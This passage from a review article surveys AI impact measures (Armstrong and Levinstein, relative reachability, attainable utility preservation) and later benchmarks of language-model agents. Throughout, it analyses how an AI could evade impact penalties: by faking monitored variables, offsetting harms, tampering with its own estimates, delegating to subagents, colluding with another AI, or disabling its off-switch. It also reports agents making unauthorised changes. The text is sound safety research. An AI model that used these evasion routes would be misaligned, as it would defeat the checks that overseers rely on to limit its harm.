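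The problem gets worse as the task gets larger. Taylor and colleagues mention curing cancer as an example, and averting a catastrophe is perhaps the extreme case. If an asteroid is heading for the Earth, the baseline is a world in which it hits. Saving everyone would be an enormous departure from that baseline, so a low-impact AI would refuse to help.

Taylor and colleagues suggest exempting effects that are caused by the task being completed. If the task is to build a house, the operator's new life there wouldn't count as impact, but stripping the neighbours' houses for materials would. They acknowledge that the division is imperfect. If the house later collapsed because of a bad design, the collapse would be exempt, while spending money on materials would count, though the operator presumably expects it. They would have the AI ask about such cases. As an example of what an exemption could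 let through, Yudkowsky describes an AI that paints cars pink using self-replicating nanomachines, which keep replicating after the cars are painted.

### Exempting the message

People usually know what good they want from an AI much better than they know what harm it might do. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore look for ways to permit particular effects. The easiest is to exempt whatever the AI says. Suppose it sends a message $O$, and a backup system sends a random message if the AI is off. The random message has some tiny chance of being identical to $O$, so both sides of the comparison can assume that $O$ was sent:

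$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X, O) - P(V_w \mid \neg X, O) \right|$$

The AI now compares two worlds in which people received the same message, from the AI in one and by luck in the other. Anything they do because of the message happens in both worlds and cancels out. A factory that the AI secretly builds appears in only one world, so it still counts as impact. A commenter under *The mathematics of reduced impact* had proposed something very similar in 2012, where the baseline was a program that idles for a billion steps and then prints the AI's answer.

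The exemption blocks the AI's other routes to influence but does nothing to make the message safe, and Armstrong and Levinstein accept that the output can still be very dangerous. Wedrifid would not have been willing to switch on an AI of this general kind unless access to its answers was limited to a few trusted people.

The random backup is also very unlikely to match a long message. With 26 letters and a space, the chance of producing a given 1,000-character message is about 1 in $10^{1431}$. The AI would have to work out what the world would be like after such an unlikely coincidence, which brings back Christiano's worry about reasoning from very improbable events.

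### Advice that luck could have given

The backup could instead be a person, a chatbot or anything else that writes sensibly, so that a coherent message would no longer reveal that the AI was on. But the AI could then minimise its impact by imitating the backup perfectly, which would make it no more useful than the backup.

Armstrong and Levinstein get around this by exempting a result instead of the message. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random device picks one if the AI is off. The operators promise to announce later whether the chosen stock outperformed all the others. Without the AI, the chosen stock does so 1 time in 1,000. The AI has to keep the world close to one in which the random device happened to pick the winner, but it may make picking the winner far more likely. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a "probability pump".

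They use the announcement because it is easier to define than becoming rich. It would be a very dangerous goal, since an AI could obtain the announcement without making anybody rich. Here it only identifies the lucky cases in a world with no AI to manipulate it.

The method suits tasks that could plausibly succeed by luck, such as picking the best of a thousand stocks, but not tasks like curing cancer, where a random recipe would almost never work. It also appears to have a gap, because it compares only worlds in which the announcement comes. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of picking the best stock and a 10% chance of killing everyone. If everyone dies, nobody is left to make the announcement, so $R$ doesn't include the disaster. Applying the penalty separately to worlds without an announcement would probably close the gap, though Armstrong and Levinstein don't discuss it.

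### Alice, Bob and the asteroid

Armstrong and Levinstein split the asteroid task between two AIs called Alice and Bob. People want to deflect the asteroid with a laser, which needs an x-coordinate from Alice and a y-coordinate from Bob. Signal $X$ switches Alice on and signal $Y$ switches Bob on, and each signal has a tiny chance of failing.

Alice's utility depends only on what happens if Bob is off. In that case the laser has no correct y-coordinate and will miss, so supplying the right x-coordinate changes almost nothing, and Alice supplies it. Bob reasons the same way about Alice. If each signal fails one time in a million, the laser gets both coordinates in all but about two cases in a million. This works without deceiving either AI, because Alice can be practically certain that Bob is on and still choose its action for the case in which Bob is off.

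Alice must also expect that nobody else will supply the y-coordinate. If astronomers had a 10% chance of working it out, the right x-coordinate would have a 10% chance of saving the Earth, which is a large impact. An early commenter on the idea pointed out that the asteroid hits in the case that matters to Alice, so any side effect that would appear only afterwards counts for nothing. Alice could buy more computers with the proceeds of a Ponzi scheme, as long as none of the investors wanted their money back before the asteroid hit. Because the asteroid would actually miss, the investors would be ruined.

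Armstrong raised what he called a critical flaw himself. Instead of supplying a coordinate, Alice could build a robot that supplies it if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. The robot's behaviour with Bob on doesn't affect Alice's score at all, yet that is almost certainly the situation it will be in. Armstrong's tentative repair was to require that even a superintelligent observer of Alice's output couldn't work out that Bob's being on or off mattered. (Subagents later became a problem for other impact measures too.)

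The arrangement also fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can walk around and meet. Each would see the other moving but have to act as if it were off. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots to invent complicated explanations for what they see, and say the robots' behaviour would probably become undefined.

### Concepts that carry over

Armstrong and Levinstein consider a way to let such robots operate in the open. Alice would work out general rules, such as "don't take over the world", for low impact in the case where Bob is off, then build a robot that follows them whether Bob is on or off. An exemption for a successful deflection might keep the robot from concluding that supplying correct coordinates is forbidden.

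Rules that work only in the case Alice cares about are harder to exclude. A robot might fit the description "if Bob is off, nothing happens; if Bob is on, a nuclear war starts", and it would be low-impact as long as Bob is off. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to say why such descriptions seem artificial. Call something "grue" if it is green and somebody examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. One can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since somebody who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

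Armstrong tried to find a test in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*. If $Z$ is a proposed concept, $Y$ means that Bob is on, and $E$ is the evidence that may come in, the test looks for concepts that make this quantity small:

$$\operatorname{Var}\left[ \log \frac{P(Y \wedge Z \mid E)\; P(\neg Y \wedge \neg Z \mid E)}{P(Y \wedge \neg Z \mid E)\; P(\neg Y \wedge Z \mid E)} \right]$$

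The fraction measures how closely $Y$ and $Z$ are associated, and the variance measures how much new evidence changes the fraction. Suppose nuclear war is independent of whether Bob is on. If $Z$ is "there is a nuclear war", the fraction is always 1 and the variance is zero. If $Z$ is instead "either there is a nuclear war or Bob is on, but not both", the fraction equals the square of the odds against war. It is 9,801 when the chance of war is 1% and falls to 1/9,801 when new evidence raises that chance to 99%. The variance is therefore large, and the test rejects the concept.

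The test isn't enough, because a robot's rules may also fail in situations that hardly ever arise while Bob is off. Armstrong therefore also limited how much having Bob on may change the probability of anything the concepts describe, and suggested a factor of 100. In his example, aiming the laser correctly would cut the chance of an asteroid strike by a factor of about ten, so the limit permits it. But a commenter noted that a factor of 100 isn't safe for something like nuclear war, because it would let a risk of 0.1% grow to 10%. Armstrong proposed lowering the factor to 2 and exempting an announcement that the asteroid had missed, which combines this method with the one for stock picks.

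The same commenter kept finding cases that seemed to get past the rules, and at one point Armstrong conceded that he might be looking at "the fatal flaw". He wasn't sure the idea was sound. If Alice couldn't design a robot within the rules, he expected Alice to do nothing, which he considered a graceful failure.

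## Evading the penalty, and the measures that followed, 2016 to 2026

### Holding the listed variables steady

An AI that controlled the world's power grids, markets and weather could make every variable on a coarse-graining list behave as it would have without the AI. It could then do as it liked with everything else. Armstrong and Levinstein accept in a footnote that an extremely powerful AI might manage this. They rely on the list to stop the AI earlier, since it would have to disturb some of the variables while gaining that much control.

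Armstrong and Levinstein also expect evasion to become much harder as the list grows, because the AI has to satisfy every constraint at once. If a takeover had only a one-in-a-million chance of disturbing any particular variable, it would still disturb about 20,000 of 20 billion variables on average. That is less reassuring if one trick works on many variables together. An AI that controls communications could send plausible signals down thousands of wires like the one that stands for the Shanghai stock exchange, though physical quantities in scattered places would be harder to fake.

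The list needs readings from the first day onwards, because one that describes the world only in fifty years' time wouldn't show a takeover followed by decades of careful imitation. The argument also assumes a rule that limits each variable separately, which the paper's formula doesn't do.

The variables don't have to matter in themselves. Naiff and Goel give the example of the moon disappearing, which would count as a high impact because of its consequences, even for people who don't care about the moon. They add that a measure can safely overestimate impact, though this makes the AI less useful.

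### Keeping the death rate constant

Yudkowsky's example of offsetting is an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the world's death rate where it was. The patients are still cured, so $u$ is no lower, and the variable for total deaths no longer shows any change. That variable helps to catch an AI that poisons people at random, but in this case it gives the AI a reason to kill.

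A longer list removes only part of the incentive. Suppose the list has separate entries for cancer deaths, other deaths and all deaths, and the penalty adds up the sizes of the changes. A cure that prevents 100 deaths lowers the first and third entries by 100 each, so the penalty is 200. If the AI also kills 100 people, cancer deaths are still down by 100, other deaths are up by 100 and all deaths are unchanged, so the penalty is again 200. These three entries give the AI no reason to prefer either option, so its choice depends on the rest of the list. A hundred extra survivors draw pensions and have children, and killing people cancels many of those effects, though it also adds to police records.

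Exempting a successful result from the penalty, as in the stock-picking example, would leave the AI with nothing to offset. But that method wouldn't work for a cure for cancer, which is too unlikely to come about by luck.

### Altering the estimates

The AI calculates $R$ itself, using its own probability estimates, $P'$. If it could alter $P'$ to predict no effects from building factories, it could build them without a penalty.

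Armstrong and Levinstein give a reason to think the AI wouldn't alter $P'$ to evade the penalty. It would have to judge the alteration with the current $P'$, which predicts that an AI with doctored estimates will go on to have a large impact, so the alteration scores badly. They don't find this fully reassuring. If the programmers define $P'$ as the output of a particular box, the AI can rewire the box and still satisfy the definition. It might also leave $P'$ alone and change how it processes information before passing it to $P'$.

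Naiff and Goel consider an agent's temptation to fake its impact estimate stronger than the better-known temptation to tamper with its reward signal, because faking the estimate frees the agent to pursue its task by any means, while faking the reward gets it only the reward. They found little research on the problem. An AI's idea of impact could also drift without tampering, because the AI learns more about the world. They compare this to people who lose their religious faith and no longer consider private blasphemy a grave matter.

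### Two AIs with the same job

Armstrong also noticed a problem with two AIs that have the same task and cover for each other. If either does nothing, the other does the whole job. Each AI therefore compares two nearly identical worlds and finds that it has almost no impact, even though together they could cover the Earth in factories. Measuring impact against a world in which the first AI was never switched on doesn't help, because the second takes over in that world as well.

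Armstrong and Levinstein mention a broader version, in which many low-impact AIs together have a large impact. They propose making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. Each would then calculate its impact as if its backup were off, and would count the factories in full.

That deals with backups, but it doesn't obviously stop small impacts from adding up. If a thousand AIs each have an impact of 0.02, each still measures only 0.02 when it ignores the other 999. Indifference can even produce a large joint impact, since it lets Alice and Bob deflect an asteroid together.

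Armstrong and Levinstein call the remedy a patch and say a proof that no problems remain would be very useful. They warn that people who keep patching an idea stop when they can't think of any more reasons it is unsafe, even though it may still be unsafe.

### The sushi and the vase

Krakovna and colleagues tested some of these incentives in gridworlds, small simulated rooms in which an agent moves one square at a time. At every step, the agent receives a reward for its task minus a weighted penalty for how much the room differs from a baseline. They compared three baselines: the room as it was at the start, as it would be if the agent had never acted, and as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The third, called stepwise inaction, comes from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli.

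In the first test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal as quickly with or without taking the sushi off the belt. In the second, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns its reward by taking the vase off. The table gives the results for one version of relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues' own measure of distance.

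| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away from the person | Saves the vase |
| Inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase |

The agent with the starting-state baseline takes the sushi because the person would otherwise eat it, after which the room could never return to its starting state. This is a simple example of a stasis incentive. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour, both failures score 0. An agent with no penalty scores 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase, so a badly designed penalty can be much worse than none.

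The vase result bears directly on the 2017 paper because, in these rooms, doing nothing has the same effect as being off, and nobody reacts to the agent's presence. "Never acted" and "never switched on" are therefore the same baseline. Putting the vase back cancels the agent's effect, as killing people after curing cancer would on a larger scale.

With stepwise inaction, the agent is penalised only once for saving the vase. From the next step onwards, the baseline includes the intact vase, so breaking it would incur a new penalty. Likewise, an AI that had cured cancer would be penalised for killing anyone afterwards. This is probably the best answer to the offsetting objection, although it has drawbacks. Naiff and Goel point out that some offsetting is desirable. For example, a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again.

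The penalty can also miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen next if the agent did nothing further, both with and without its latest action. But doing nothing can cause harm too. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway.

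### Counting what remains possible

Relative reachability measures distance by how many states of the room the agent can no longer reach, or can reach only more slowly:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\text{reach}(s'_t, s) - \text{reach}(s_t, s),\ 0\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the present state, $s'_t$ is the baseline and $S$ is the set of all possible states. The function $\text{reach}(x, s)$ is 1 if the agent is already at $s$, lower if getting there from $x$ takes time, and 0 if it can't get there.

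A simpler measure checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline, so it gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated this with a box that blocks the agent's path. Pushing the box in either direction is irreversible, so the simpler measure gives both pushes the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter route, which jams the box in a corner. Relative reachability gives the push into the corner a larger penalty because it makes more states unreachable, so the agent takes the longer route.

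Nobody has to choose variables for this measure, but the agent has to compare every pair of states, which is impractical outside a gridworld. The formula also weights all states equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback, which would make the measure depend on human values again.

Turner and colleagues measure impact by the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its task. $Q_i(s, a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect to collect under the $i$-th function after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The agent's reward for its task, $r$, becomes:

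$$r(s, a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s, \varnothing)}$$

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, and the agent could collect 10 points on each if it did nothing. Breaking a vase lowers one of these scores to 7, for a penalty of 3/30, or 0.1, before weighting by $\lambda$. Seizing a factory raises all three to 20, for a penalty of 1. Because the penalty covers gains in power as well as losses, it directly addresses the worry about AIs that acquire resources.

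The auxiliary functions can be random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30, though as few as five were enough in one test. In five gridworlds, they compared a planning version of their method to relative reachability and to an ordinary agent with no penalty.

| The agent should avoid | Attainable utility | Relative reachability | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Passes | Passes | Fails |
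| Bumping into a person | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Disabling its off-switch | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The off-switch test shows why an impact penalty has to count gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that prevents its own shutdown keeps abilities it was about to lose, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it from doing so. An agent passes the test if it lets people turn it off, but an agent halfway through constructing a building would still need to know how to stop safely.

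Relative reachability did worse here partly because it used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their design choices, so the results are stronger evidence for those choices than for attainable utility itself. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later applied the attainable utility method to larger, random worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules turn cells on and off. With a single random auxiliary function, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects.

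### Leaving the work to another machine

A penalty on one agent's abilities may not cover a second agent that the first one builds. Armstrong showed in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) that this can undermine attainable utility preservation. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the builder can set a subagent running and then do nothing for ever. The builder's penalty is zero from then on, whatever the subagent does, because the builder's behaviour matches the baseline.

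Building the subagent could still incur a penalty. Armstrong found ways to avoid this penalty in simple gridworlds and argued that a more capable agent, with more actions to choose from, could find ways to avoid it elsewhere. The subagent has less freedom under the inaction baseline. Its presence weakens a rule against having the power to change something into a rule against actually changing it. Rules that require the builder to preserve its own abilities still apply, because the builder is penalized for losing them even if it has a subagent.

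Extending the penalty to subagents requires a definition of a subagent. In some of Armstrong's examples, a rolling boulder could take the subagent's place, and it makes no sense to ask what a boulder could have achieved if it had pursued a different goal. Subagents are also one case of a wider weakness. If a penalty depends on what an agent could do in future, the agent can lower it by restricting its own options.

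Naiff and Goel explain why a list of world variables is less vulnerable to this problem. If a factory changes the air or the electricity supply, the list registers the change whether the AI built the factory itself, used a subagent or persuaded a person to build it. An AI with more power can still get around the list more easily, but it gains no special advantage by delegating the work.

This protection also depends on the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein compare against a world where the AI was never switched on. Its subagent doesn't exist in that world, so everything the subagent does counts as impact. With stepwise inaction, a subagent that is already running appears on both sides of the comparison, so its later actions may cancel out. Stepwise inaction therefore prevents offsetting best, but it makes subagents harder to control than Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline does.

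Naiff and Goel describe a 2022 penalty by Griffin and colleagues that again uses a list of features. If $d_t$ is the distance from the baseline at step $t$, the penalty at each step is $\gamma d_{t+1} - d_t$, where $\gamma$ slightly discounts the future. The penalty is positive when the distance grows and negative when it shrinks. Over a whole task the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only a penalty for the final state. A robot can therefore open a door and close it again with no overall penalty, but it would presumably also get a negative penalty for putting back the vase.

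### The debate in 2019

By 2019, some researchers doubted that even a perfect impact measure would help much. Turner asked why and suggested several possible reasons. A penalty takes time and computing power, so developers in a race might drop it, and the first to drop it or set it too low could cause the catastrophe the others had avoided. The world might also go wrong gradually, without any one AI having a large impact.

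Christiano argued that people would want AI to help them negotiate agreements, build safer AI and manage rapid change, and that the danger was gradually losing control of events. He didn't see in what sense those bad futures involved more impact than the good ones. Low impact would make sense if people could build an AI that transformed the world, had agreed not to, and mainly feared doing so by accident. He thought that situation unlikely.

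Defenders replied that impact measures were never meant to solve the whole problem. A penalty could restrain an AI while it was still learning what people want, limit the damage from a system in training, or suit an AI with one narrow job. Research on impact might also clarify related ideas such as safe shutdown. These replies answer the complaint that low impact doesn't teach an AI human values, but not the one about competition. One defender conceded that a low-impact AI might be unable to compete with AIs that had no such penalty.

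### Shutdown and language models, 2025 and 2026

The recent studies below don't use Armstrong and Levinstein's formulas. Researchers, including Marklund and colleagues, still cite the 2017 paper, but most work that uses an impact penalty follows Krakovna or Turner. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025), for example, adopts stepwise inaction.

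Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), applies attainable utility preservation to the shutdown problem. The agent has five utility functions, which reward it for deferring to people, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The weights ensure that the task never outweighs the other four. The low-impact function is:

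$$U_4 = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left| \mathbb{E}_{b_\varnothing}[u_i] - \mathbb{E}_{b'}[u_i] \right|$$

The $u_i$ are $k$ auxiliary utility functions, $b'$ is what the agent believes about the world after acting, and $b_\varnothing$ is what it would expect if it had done nothing at that step. This looks much like Armstrong and Levinstein's measure based on many utility functions, but it takes an average instead of a maximum and uses a skipped action instead of a blocked switch-on signal. Nayebi credits Turner and colleagues and doesn't cite the 2017 paper.

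The design also addresses tampering and subagents. One auxiliary function checks that the agent's values haven't changed, and any subagent that the agent starts through an explicit "spawn" action inherits the same five functions. Armstrong's boulder would not be started that way, so the rule would not cover it. Nayebi proves limits on the probability of failure if the errors in the agent's learned values and planning are small enough, but says the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

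The older measures are hard to apply to such models. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that they suit simple environments like gridworlds, because they require an agent to observe the state of its world, and advanced agents work in environments that nobody can fully observe. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* avoids part of this problem by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers. It cites Armstrong and Levinstein only as related work.

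Other researchers test how often language-model agents cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. The rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, though stronger models have since appeared. Many of the failures came from ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward an email when two emails fit the description. The models were told to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking 38.8% of the time. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the runs that achieved the goal also included an unauthorised change.

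The test needs no baseline world because each task comes with a list of permitted changes, and any other change counts as a side effect. A permitted change counts as zero, however large it is. This brings back the lists that low impact was supposed to make unnecessary, though a list of what an office assistant may do is far shorter than a list of everything a powerful AI must not do.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents for similar failures, in which an agent finishes a harmless task but also deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals that their instructions never mention. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools lets a provider mark a tool as destructive, but the label is only advisory.

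Explicit penalties still have a use. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that could do each other favours, which sometimes harmed an absent team. A penalty for harming that team cut the share of harmful favours from 43.9% to 24.1% in cases designed to tempt the agents. It also lowered the share of requests they granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic reports of errors caused by their earlier changes seemed to help the agents find safer ways to do the favours instead of refusing them.
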